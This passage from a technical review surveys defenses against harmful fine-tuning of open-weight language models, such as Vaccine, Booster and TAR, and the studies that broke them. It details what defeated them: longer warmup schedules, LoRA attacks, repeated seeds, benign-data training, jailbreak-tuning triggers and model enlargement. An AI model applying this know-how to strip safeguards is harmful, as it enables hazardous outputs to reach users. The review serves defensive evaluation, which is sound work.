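The second experiment, from *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, varies the number of epochs while the data stay the same. It fine-tunes every weight of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and reports the harmful score for each of five 125-step epochs.

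| Epochs | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 29.5 | 30.3 | 22.1 |

Booster's gain is 7.0 points after one epoch, peaks at 9.6 after two, and falls to 2.8 after five. VAA's gain is 9.2 points after the first epoch and 11.0 after the fifth, so its protection does not fade in this test, even though the model becomes steadily more harmful. VAA would fail a test that checked only whether harmfulness rises during training. Its gain also holds on Llama 7B, staying at about 13 points from the first epoch to the fifth. But the run is short, at 625 steps, and after the first epoch the attack shifts the undefended model's score by at most about six points, which leaves little room to see a defense weaken.

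Longer training can weaken a defense even when the data stays the same, as it did for Booster, but making the file purely harmful has a larger effect. Vaccine's decline in Lisa's longer tests also suggests that longer training weakens defenses, although the number of harmful examples increased in those tests too.

### The runs at the defenses' own learning rate

Most of the defense papers use a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the lowest of the three rates that Zloczower and colleagues tested. All 24 defended runs at this rate ended with a more harmful model. The paper doesn't give a separate average for these runs, but a minimum can be worked out from its other figures.

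The 72 runs had an average increase of 0.372, or about 26.8 in total. No run rose by more than 0.520, and VAA on Zephyr can't have risen by more than 0.069 at any rate. The 48 runs at the two higher rates therefore account for at most

46 × 0.520 + 2 × 0.069 ≈ 24.1.

The remaining 2.7 must come from the 24 runs at 1×10⁻⁵, so their average increase is at least 0.11. The real average is probably well above this, because the calculation assumes that nearly every run at the higher rates reached the maximum. Some runs at 1×10⁻⁵ may still have risen very little.

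These runs do not repeat the defenses' original tests, even though the learning rate is the same, because the adapters' multipliers (α/r) differ. Multiplying the peak learning rate by α/r and by the number of steps gives a rough comparison with the default attack on Booster:

- Booster's default test: 10⁻⁵ × 0.125 × 2,000 = 0.0025
- Zloczower and colleagues: 10⁻⁵ × 2 × 3,375 = 0.0675

The second attack is 27 times as large by this measure, without accounting for the difference in rank. The additional steps contribute a factor of only 1.7, and the adapter's settings contribute the remaining factor of 16.

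In the study, these defenses fail under a budget that an attacker with the weights could easily manage. The study does not show what would happen if the default attack on Booster continued for 10,000 or 20,000 steps with the same adapter and the same mix of film reviews and harmful examples.

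## What do searches over many attack settings find?

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with a single random seed. An attacker who holds the weights can repeat an attack as often as they like, with small changes each time, and keep the model that suits them best. A defense therefore has to survive the best of many attempts, and evaluators can only test this by making many attempts themselves.

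### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published tests of RepNoise and TAR with small changes. They attacked the models the developers had released, so errors in retraining the defenses cannot explain their results.

The tested TAR model is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons. The attack is meant to restore that knowledge and is scored by accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology. The original Llama model answers about 71% correctly, and the TAR model about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

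The original RepNoise code presented the attack's training examples in a fixed order, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first changed this by shuffling the examples and running each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of these runs. But at learning rates of 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵, the worst of the five runs left RepNoise almost as harmful as the undefended model, whereas its gain in the original tests had been about 0.6.

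TAR was just as sensitive to the seed. Qi and colleagues repeated three full-parameter attacks from Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR paper, each lasting 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. The paper had reported that two failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45%. With five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with Hugging Face's widely used open-source trainer. The attacks became more successful and varied less between seeds, and the RepNoise model became about as harmful as the undefended one. An error in the original RepNoise attack code may account for part of the difference. That code trained the model to predict the prompts and the filler that pads short examples to equal length, whereas the new code trained it only on the answers. The team also changed how the model generated its answers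 during testing, so the trainer may not explain the whole difference.

The success of attacks on TAR depended on the learning-rate schedule. One of the original attacks raised the rate over 30 steps and then held it constant, and its results varied widely between seeds. With a warmup of 100 steps followed by a cosine decay, the attack restored most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR produces extremely large gradients in the first few steps of an attack, which can wreck the model before it relearns anything, and a slow warmup keeps those first updates small.

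Training a LoRA adapter instead of every weight also largely defeated TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found this, but only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main table gives the average over all 28. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%. That would look like a complete success for the defense, even though an attacker could use one of the two attacks that worked.

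RepNoise and TAR both failed even when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. One set of examples taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary instructions selected for their effect on safety. Fine-tuning the TAR model on general biology text, which the defense was supposed to let it learn from, also restored much of the hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues argue that if training on unrelated data brings the knowledge back, the defense had probably hidden it rather than removed it.

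The last change involved no training. An earlier release of the TAR model scored 24% on WMDP-Bio when the evaluators gave it the bare question and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when they used Llama's normal chat format and read the answer from the model's full reply. A second release did not show this jump, but it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and solved only 4.8% of GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

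### Which changes enlarged the budget?

Most of these attacks used no more computation per run than the ones the defenses had apparently survived. This comparison relies on estimates that Qi and colleagues published for most of the attacks.

| Change | Computation per run | Change to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Same | None |
| Standard trainer | Similar | None |
| Longer warmup and cosine decay (TAR) | Same | Summed learning rate roughly halved |
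| LoRA instead of all weights (TAR) | 0.8 times | Fewer weights trained |
| 100 harmless examples (RepNoise) | 0.3 to 0.5 times the largest original attack | No harmful data |
| General biology text (TAR) | 2.8 times | No text from the hazardous set |
| Chat format (TAR) | None | None, as there is no training |

The learning-rate schedule is part of the optimization budget, but the seed, trainer and chat format are not. The new schedule was more successful than the original and used less of the budget. Over 1,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, the learning rates sum to about 0.020 under the original schedule and about 0.010 under the new one, if its cosine curve ends at zero. Only the attack with general biology text needed substantially more computation than the attack it replaced.

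Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues defeated it in 1,000. The original attacks that failed had enough steps to succeed, but their other settings were poorly chosen. Trying five seeds takes five times as much compute as trying one, so an evaluation also has to state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### How TamperBench searches

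Qi and colleagues chose their changes by hand after studying how the defenses worked. *TamperBench* automates the search and applies it to 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five of the 21 are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The benchmark includes nine attacks:

- Two fine-tune the model on harmful examples, one by changing every weight and the other through LoRA.
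- One uses harmful examples translated into French.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when it appears.
- Two train on harmless text from books, one with all weights and one with LoRA, to represent users who damage safeguards by accident.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimizes artificial inputs to the model instead.

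The software runs 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each model, using the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. The ninth attack has fixed settings because a single run takes seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

| Setting | Values in the search |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
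| Prompt format | Three options |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| LoRA alpha | Always twice the rank |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Training examples | 1,350 |
| Optimizer | AdamW |

With 1,350 examples and a batch size of 16, one pass through the data takes about 85 steps, so the longest runs make 12 passes. If all the examples are harmful, these runs train the model on 16,384 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with 2,000 in the default attack on Booster.

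The LoRA multiplier, alpha divided by rank, is always 2. At the lowest learning rate, the product of learning rate and multiplier is therefore 2×10⁻⁶, compared with 1.25×10⁻⁶ in the default Booster attack. By this rough measure, even the smallest updates in the search are larger than those in Booster's own test. The highest setting, a learning rate of 10⁻³ for 1,024 steps, probably ruins most models, which is appropriate for the upper end of a sweep.

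The benchmark also limits how much capability an attack may destroy, measured by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten answer options. Of the 40 trials, it discards those that lower accuracy by more than 10% relative to the model before the attack, then reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The limit makes a large difference for some models. Full-parameter training reduced one defended Llama model's accuracy from 40% to zero, and without the limit the benchmark would have counted this as a successful attack.

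### A larger budget changed the ranking of defenses

The defended Llama models use five methods: TAR, latent adversarial training, circuit breaking, Triplet and ReFAT. The *TamperBench* team downloaded the versions that the methods' developers had published. Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal processing, and Triplet extends this by pushing the internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart. ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing while training suppresses the internal signal behind refusals.

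An earlier version of the benchmark used much less harmful data. Its direct attacks trained on 64 harmful examples, and its jailbreak-tuning attacks trained on 5,000 examples, of which 100 (2%) were harmful. The later version uses 1,350 examples for both kinds of attack, all of them harmful. Together, the two versions test the same kinds of attack with amounts of harmful data that differ by a factor of 13 to 21.

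With the smaller datasets, Triplet looked like the best defense. The table shows results for the two strongest defenses in that version, followed by the refusal rates in both versions. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts the model still refuses, averaged over the malicious attacks.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average score, earlier | Highest score, earlier | Refusal rate, earlier | Refusal rate, later |
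|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.09–0.13 |
| TAR | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Triplet lowered the average score by a third but barely changed the highest, so an attacker who tried all nine attacks could still have reached nearly the same score. In its abstract for a 2026 conference, *TamperBench* nevertheless described Triplet as often the most robust defense. With the larger datasets, the refusal rates of models defended with Triplet, circuit breaking, ReFAT or latent adversarial training fell to about that of the undefended model. These defenses may still make harmful answers less specific or less convincing, which would also lower a StrongREJECT score.

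Only TAR kept a clearly higher refusal rate, but the defense had already reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack began, to 16% compared with 44% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers that didn't name an option, but accuracy was still only 24% when a second model graded the answers by their content. Less capable models also tend to receive lower StrongREJECT scores, because the score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is. After the attacks, the benchmark's undefended Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the smaller one scored 0.76 and the larger 0.84. Lost ability therefore probably accounts for some of TAR's apparent protection, though it doesn't explain why TAR refuses more often.

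The search also tested whether full-parameter training is the stronger attack. For 14 of the 21 models in the earlier version, LoRA did at least as much damage as full-parameter training on the same harmful data, without a greater loss of capability. PATCHER's learning-rate experiments included some such cases, and the benchmark results suggest they were not unusual.

### Are the defenses badly tuned, or are the attacks too strong?

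Developers of a defense can object that outside evaluators didn't set it up properly. The objection is reasonable, because settings often don't transfer between models. When the *TamperBench* team reimplemented SDD, the published learning rate had little effect, and they had to use one 40 times as high. But their version of T-Vaccine did better than the original, with a harmful score of 7% compared with the 15% that Liu and colleagues had reported.

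To test the objection, the team also searched for good defense settings. They used the weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. At a batch size of 16, that is at most 1,024 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. They first found the attack settings that did the most damage to the undefended model. They then ran 30 trials each for Booster and a variant of TAR, looking for the defense settings that left the lowest StrongREJECT score after that attack. For Booster, the search covered the strength of its penalty, the size of its simulated harmful step, the amount of alignment data, and nine other settings.

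Under this attack, tuned Booster scored 0.07, while the undefended Qwen3-8B scored 0.56. This shows that Booster can protect a modern model it was not developed on, and that the team's implementation is sound. Under the strong LoRA attack, however, the default and tuned versions scored at least 0.82.

If Booster had failed there only because of poor settings, the tuned version should have kept at least part of its advantage. However, the team tuned the defenses only against the weak attack. Settings tuned against the strong attack might work better, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some version of Booster would survive it.

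The score of 0.07 may also make Booster look stronger than it is. The defender searched for settings that work against one fixed attack, chosen for the damage it did to the undefended model. A real attacker moves last and could use the same 64 steps to search again for settings that work on the defended model. A fair comparison would let both sides search, with the attacker going second.

The result for TAR is harder to interpret because the team tuned a simplified version called TAR-V. The original simulates 64-step attacks during training, while TAR-V simulates only one-step attacks, so TAR-V's failure is weak evidence about the original. When the team tested its own implementation of the original against five attacks from the TAR paper, it did only slightly better than no defense (0.717 compared with 0.760). TAR-V comes from the code that Liu and colleagues published with T-Vaccine. If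 they used the same code in their comparison, T-Vaccine's lead of about four points was over a version of TAR without its most distinctive feature, the simulation of multi-step attacks.

### What a search can and cannot show

If a single run gives a low harmful score, evaluators cannot tell whether the defense is robust or the attack used a poor learning rate, schedule or seed. Searching over settings separately for each model removes much of this doubt, because the most damaging settings differ between models and a defense may only change which settings those are. The undefended reference model needs its own search too, because otherwise evaluators would compare the best attack on the defended model with an arbitrary attack on the undefended one.

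Repeated attempts matter because the attacker needs only one success. If a single run succeeds with probability q, the probability that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and over 99.9% in 40. A defense that stops 80% of attempts therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who can make 40. Five seeds are also too few for a reliable test, since evaluators would miss such an attack about a third of the time.

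Reporting the best of many runs favors the attacker. This is partly realistic, because attackers can also discard their failures if they can recognize a success, which they can usually do with the same public tests that evaluators use. But part of the highest score is luck in the measurement. If 40 settings were equally damaging and each score had a standard error of 0.02, the highest would on average be about 0.04 too high. Testing the highest-scoring model again on new prompts would remove this error. The error is too small to affect the finding that every defense scored at least 0.82, but large enough to make Triplet's 0.87 indistinguishable from the undefended model's 0.88.

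The capability limit introduces a different kind of error. In the earlier version of *TamperBench*, the MMLU-Pro test has only 140 questions. The undefended Llama model answers about 62 of them correctly, and the limit allows an attack to reduce that number by six. TAR answers about 22 correctly before the attack, so the limit allows a drop of only two. Differences of that size can easily arise by chance, so the benchmark may discard some effective attacks on TAR and make it look more robust than it is.

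The search procedure may also underestimate the attacker for every model. It maximizes the StrongREJECT score and applies the capability limit only afterwards, so it can use many of its 40 trials on settings that damage capability too much to count. When the team relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, scores rose sharply for Triplet and three of the Qwen3 models. Some of that increase reflects a real trade-off between harmfulness and capability, but a search that applied the limit from the start might have found stronger attacks within it.

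A search can only find attacks within the ranges it covers. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *TamperBench* ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples, and the best reached a StrongREJECT score of about 0.63. Allowing two other optimizers made no difference, but increasing the data to 3,000 harmful examples raised the best score to about 0.70. The main benchmark fixes the data at 1,350 examples and the batch size at 16, so its highest scores are only lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. Forty trials also cannot cover all the settings within its ranges, since the LoRA attacks have 144 combinations of steps, schedule, prompt format and rank before the learning rate is chosen.

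The best score also doesn't show how much training the attacker needed to reach it. Dahlgren and Muhamed capture this by measuring the model throughout the attack. The benchmark could report the best score for each number of training steps, which would similarly show how large a budget each defense can withstand.

Searching takes evaluators a lot of compute. Forty trials of each of eight attacks make 320 fine-tuning runs per model, or 6,720 for all 21 models, and each run needs a safety test and a capability test. An attacker interested in one model needs far less compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step full-parameter attack on TAR takes about 9×10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. That is less than 40 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, running at about 40% of its peak speed. Forty such runs would take about a day on one chip, not counting the tests. Once someone publishes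 settings that work, the next attacker needs only one run.

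## Why does protection fade beyond the budget it was built for?

To make a model withstand fine-tuning, a developer has to simulate the future attack during the model's training. The simulated attack is always smaller than what an attacker can do. Depending on the defense, it may be a perturbation of limited size, a single training step or a short training run. The model learns to resist the simulated attack, but nothing in the released weights guarantees that it will resist a larger one. Its protection may still last longer than the simulated attack, by an amount that depends on how the defense works and how the attacker trains.

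### The attacker inside each objective

Vaccine looks for weights w that solve

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w, ε).

Here L is the model's average error on its safety examples, ε is a disturbance added to the activations of every layer, and ρ is the largest total size the disturbance may have. The inner part finds the most damaging disturbance, and the outer part trains the model to give safe answers in spite of it. To find the disturbance cheaply, Huang and colleagues treat the error as a straight slope around the current activations. The worst disturbance then has length ρ and points along the gradient:

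ε* = ρ ∇L / ‖∇L‖.

This imagined attacker shifts activations directly, while a real one shifts them by changing weights. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix W by ΔW, the layer's output for an input x shifts by ΔW·x. This shift can keep growing as the attack moves the weights farther, but ρ was fixed during alignment. In the Vaccine experiments, the undefended model's activations began to drift sharply after about 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and its error on the safety examples rose after about 1,500.

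A larger ρ prepares the model for a stronger attacker but makes it less useful. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score after the attack fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. The defense can also do better on its objective without making the model less harmful. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 cut the model's error on its safety examples after the attack to about a sixth, but the harmful score stayed at 54.4%. A model can therefore keep the safe answers it was trained on and still comply with new harmful requests.

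Booster simulates a training step. Its objective is

min_w f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)],

where f is the error on safe answers, h is the error on harmful answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much one step of length α lowers the error on harmful answers. (This α has nothing to do with LoRA's alpha.) The default value is 0.1.

By a rough calculation, that simulated step is short compared with the attack. An Adam-type optimizer moves each trained weight by roughly the learning rate η, so a step that changes n weights has a length of about η√n. If Booster's adapter covers two attention matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, n is about 16.8 million, and a step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ has a length of about 0.04. The default attack could therefore cover the simulated distance in three of its 2,000 steps. Successive steps partly cancel, so the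 real count is higher, but probably still a small part of the run.

Booster still lowered the harmful score by 25.4 points at the end of that attack. Its protection outlasted the simulated step, so a defense that simulates only a short attack will not necessarily fail against a longer one.

Lengthening Booster's simulated step doesn't help. Huang and colleagues found harmful scores of 72.4% with α at 0.5 and 78.0% with α at 1, compared with 31.8% without the simulated step. They suggest that training becomes unstable and that such a long step no longer resembles a real attack. The penalty formula may also be a reason. The penalty shrinks if the model's error on harmful answers stays high after the simulated step, but also if that error is already low before the step because the model has learned those answers. These two effects nearly cancel when the step is short, but they may not when it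 is long, and alignment could then teach the model some harmful answers.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate longer attacks. Their defense, TAR, solves

min_θ λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ).

In this formula, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning run of K steps, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. (The TAR paper instead uses K for the number of attacks sampled at each update.) L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the run, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. K is 64 in the standard recipe for refusing harmful requests, while the paper's threat model allows an attacker 1,000 to 5,000 steps, 16 to 78 times as many.

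Even within the simulated run, protection can be uneven. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps but stayed low later in the run. They had more success training the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually impeded the simulated attacker throughout the run. A real attack can still differ from the simulated ones in its early steps, and Qi and colleagues largely defeated TAR by lengthening the attack's warmup.

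### Four templates and two strategies

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defenses into four templates by how each represents the attacker. All four templates include an alignment loss, L_align, which combines the error on refusals with the error on ordinary tasks, L_c.

| Template | Training objective | What it protects against | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max_{δ∈Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | Disturbances δ within a fixed set Δ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
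| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Reuse of harmful features the model has during defense training | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), with θ′ = SimAttack(θ) | A short training run | Booster, TAR, MLAC, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Harmful training that also damages ordinary ability | SDD, SEAM |

L_h is the error on harmful answers, R_purge penalizes useful structure in the model's internal representation of harmful text, and R scores the model after the simulated attack. The templates overlap. KT-IPA combines two of them, and the paper lists AntiDote, which trains against generated harmful adapters, under the robust region but also discusses it as a simulated attack. LoX strengthens the main directions in which safety training moved the weights, without additional training.

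The paper also distinguishes two strategies. Twelve of the defenses use anchoring, which is meant to keep the model from learning harmful behavior. CTRAP, SDD and SEAM use self-destruction, which lets the model learn that behavior but is meant to ruin its general ability in the process. Either strategy can use a simulated attack. Booster trains the model to learn little from the simulated step, whereas CTRAP trains it to produce only a meaningless word afterward.

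The two strategies have different weak points. SEAM, for example, trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers, g_h, opposes the gradient for ordinary tasks, g_c. A small step on harmful data then changes the ordinary error by about −η g_h·g_c, which is an increase when the gradients oppose each other. If the training data contain both kinds of examples in equal measure, the change is about

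−η (g_h·g_c + ‖g_c‖²).

If the gradients have equal length, this is a decrease unless they point in exactly opposite directions, and the same is true of the harmful error. The coupling therefore constrains an attacker who trains only on harmful data much more than one who also trains the model to stay capable.

A defense that really removed harmful information would not depend on the attacker's budget in the same way, because the attacker would have to teach the model that information again. In tests on hazardous biology by Rosati and colleagues, models defended with RepNoise and TAR regained 60% accuracy after about 30 and 66 steps, respectively, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At the same rate, a model whose developers had filtered such material out of its original training data reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. At 3×10⁻⁵, the filtered model reached 60% after about 126 steps, so even this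 protection depended on the learning rate. The filtered model also has a different base, which may account for part of the gap. Filtering is harder to apply to harmful requests in general, since a model can answer many of them with ordinary knowledge and writing skills.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, defenses erode because continued training moves the model beyond the region or simulated run that its defense covers. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly, because the researchers measured harmfulness and capability, not whether a model had left the protected region. They also did not test any defense based on removing information.

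### A smaller gradient need not mean smaller steps

For a short simulated step, Booster's penalty has a simple form. If u = ∇h/‖∇h‖ is the direction of the harmful gradient, then to first order

h(w − αu) ≈ h(w) − α ∇h(w)·u = h(w) − α‖∇h(w)‖.

Subtracting this from h(w) leaves

penalty ≈ α‖∇h(w)‖.

Booster therefore favors weights where the error on harmful answers has a small gradient. Huang and colleagues note that earlier researchers penalized gradient size in a similar way to help models generalize.

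The effect of a small gradient on an attack's speed depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, each step moves the model by η times the gradient and reduces the error by about η‖∇h‖². If the gradient is ten times smaller, the model moves a tenth as far and the error falls a hundredth as much.

Adam-type optimizers largely remove the effect on movement. Their update is approximately

η m / √v,

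where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Multiply every gradient by 0.1, and m and √v both become ten times smaller, so their ratio stays the same. The model moves as far as before. Its error falls a tenth as much at first, because the slope is gentler, but it leaves the gentle region just as quickly. The argument assumes that all the gradients shrink together. If the average shrinks while the random variation between batches does not, Adam's steps in the harmful direction do become smaller.

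Mixing in ordinary data changes the result. With a poison ratio of p, the average gradient is

g = (1 − p) g_benign + p g_harmful.

When 10% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, and harmful and benign examples produce equally large gradients, the harmful part of the combined gradient is one ninth the size of the benign part. A defense that makes the harmful gradient ten times smaller reduces this to one ninetieth. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so it doesn't restore the lost share. But because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, the harmful part can regain its influence on weights that the benign data hardly affect.

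This may help explain why Booster helped in the CTRAP experiments when a quarter of the data was harmful but not when all of it was. The purely harmful file also contained four times as many harmful examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient's size.

### A toy example of leaving a flat region

Suppose that a defense places the model on nearly flat ground, close to a point where the harmful gradient is zero. Let x be the model's distance from that point, and let the slope grow in proportion to x. Plain gradient descent then multiplies the distance by the same factor at every step:

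x(t+1) = (1 + c) x(t).

The constant c is the learning rate times the rate at which the slope steepens. The number of steps needed to grow by a factor F is

ln F / ln(1 + c).

With c = 0.01, the distance grows 100-fold in about 463 steps and 1,000-fold in about 694. If a defender places the model ten times closer to the flat point, the attacker therefore needs only about 231 more steps to make up for it, and each further factor of ten adds the same number.

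Raising the learning rate is even easier for the attacker. If the rate is five times larger, c becomes 0.05, and 1,000-fold growth takes about 142 steps instead of 694. Each tenfold improvement in the starting point then delays the attacker by only 47 steps.

Adam weakens this defense further because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. At a fixed 0.001 per step, going from x = 0.01 to x = 1 takes 990 steps. Starting from x = 0.001 takes 999, so making the starting value ten times smaller adds only nine steps.

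The example only illustrates how delay can work. A real model has billions of weights, and flat ground is only one way a defense might resist training. Zloczower and colleagues use a similar picture but warn that it has not been established for every anchoring defense. TAR's training for refusals, for instance, need not flatten the harmful error. The results from Zloczower and colleagues also give little sign of long delays. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, whereas a wide plateau should have made it rise later.

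### Simulating more of the attack

If the simulated attack is too short, an obvious remedy is to lengthen it. PATCHER does this with runs of 300 steps, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives a theoretical reason for it. The defender wants the gradient that would improve safety after a real attack of T_test steps, but trains with one computed after a simulated attack of T_train steps. Proposition 1 limits the relative error σ between the two:

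σ ≤ η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)] + O(η²).

M₋ and M₊ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful error and the safe error can change. G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one over the part of the attack that the defender did not simulate. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term. The O(η²) terms are negligible at small learning rates.

The proof assumes that the real attack uses plain gradient descent with the same harmful data and learning rate as the simulated one. It also assumes that the simulated attack is at most as long as the real one, that both error functions are smooth, and that the learning rate is small. The tests use AdamW and different harmful examples, so they do not meet all these conditions. The proof concerns only the accuracy of the defender's gradient, and its result is not a limit on how harmful the attacked model can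 become.

The term η M₋ T_test remains even for a defender who simulates the full attack, because the defender saves computation by ignoring how changing the released weights would alter the course of the attack. In the default test, η is 10⁻⁵ and T_test is 2,000, so this term is 0.02 M₋. If M₋ is above 50, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees that the defender's updates help.

The PATCHER team tested the idea by varying the number of simulated steps. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 steps, improved quickly up to 300, and improved more slowly after that. The team considers this close to what the proposition predicts, but the bound would shrink at a constant rate until the simulation reached 2,000 steps, the length of the attack. Going from 50 to 300 simulated steps also reduces the gap to that attack by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700 steps, which is a small change for such a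 large improvement in protection. The experiment supports simulating longer attacks, but something other than the gap in steps must explain most of the result.

The team attributes the diminishing returns to the simulated and real attacks using different data, which makes their paths drift apart as they get longer. Other results suggest that the direction in which an attack moves the weights matters as well as the distance. PATCHER kept its advantage when the team ran the test attack for more steps on the same data, but its protection weakened when they added more data. It lost nearly all its advantage when the attack used a different training objective, which rewards the model for preferring harmful answers to refusals. That attack succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 46.8% against the undefended model. A defense can therefore withstand more steps than it simulated and still fail against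 an attack of ordinary length that moves the weights in another direction.

Simulated attacks can also go out of date. PATCHER saves time by reusing the weight changes from one simulated attack for many defense updates, even though the model changes with each update. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of prompts, was 13% to 14% with 200 or 500 updates per simulated attack and 21% with the default 1,000.

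Simulating longer attacks more often takes the defender more steps than the attacker needs for the attack itself. PATCHER's 15 simulated attacks total 4,500 steps. If each ran as long as the 2,000-step test attack, they would total 30,000 steps, while the attacker would still need only 2,000.

### Making the model hard to train

Rosati and colleagues increase the curvature of the loss landscape instead of flattening it. They argue that high curvature forces an attacker to use a smaller learning rate than a flat region would allow, because large steps overshoot and make training unstable. For plain gradient descent, a safe learning rate is about one divided by the largest curvature. If the curvature is high enough, the only stable rates are so small that the updates have no numerical effect.

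The SpecDef defense raises the curvature by changing the weights' spectrum, the set of factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs. In a few layers, it multiplies the largest of these factors by a very large number, and it adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Benchmark scores changed by at most about one point. In a harmful fine-tuning test on Llama-3.1-8B, the undefended model became harmful within 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of one million, attacks at all five learning rates tested wrecked the model within about 10 steps.

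SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a main reason to publish a model's weights. Small multipliers can even speed up attacks that use Adam-type optimizers. A knowledgeable attacker can also undo the defense by making the model larger. Rosati and colleagues prove that this weakness applies to a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training.

The model size an attacker needs to undo SpecDef grows much more slowly than the strength of the defense. For a model with 360 million parameters, a multiplier of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the defended model about four times larger. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold, to 10 million, increased this only to about ten times. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods for preventing people from removing safeguards by accident. They conclude that security against a determined attacker will need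 methods that do more than slow training.

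## When is a small attack budget a fair test?

A small attack budget is a fair test if no attacker can exceed it. Vaccine, Lisa and Booster all assume that a provider runs the fine-tuning, and Booster calls harmful fine-tuning "a security issue faced by the LLM service provider". Such a provider can fix the learning rate, cap the number of epochs and train only a LoRA adapter. If it does, it need not worry that a defense fails at ten times the usual learning rate, because no customer can train at that rate.

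According to older advice that Zloczower and colleagues cite from research on manipulated inputs, few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. An attacker using a fine-tuning service is one exception, because the provider can end every run at step 100.

### What a provider gains by controlling the run

Control over the fine-tuning run also makes other defenses more useful. In the Lisa experiments, Vaccine alone no longer helped after 20,000 steps, and Lisa alone left a harmful score of 40.2%. When Huang and colleagues aligned the model with Vaccine and then fine-tuned it with Lisa, the score fell to 32.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on film reviews.

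Adding Vaccine to Lisa lowered the score under attack by 7.9 points, probably because Lisa holds the model close to its starting point and Vaccine makes that starting point safer. After fine-tuning on clean data, the model with Vaccine scored 8.0 points lower than the undefended model. A test of Vaccine alone therefore understates its value to a provider that also uses Lisa.

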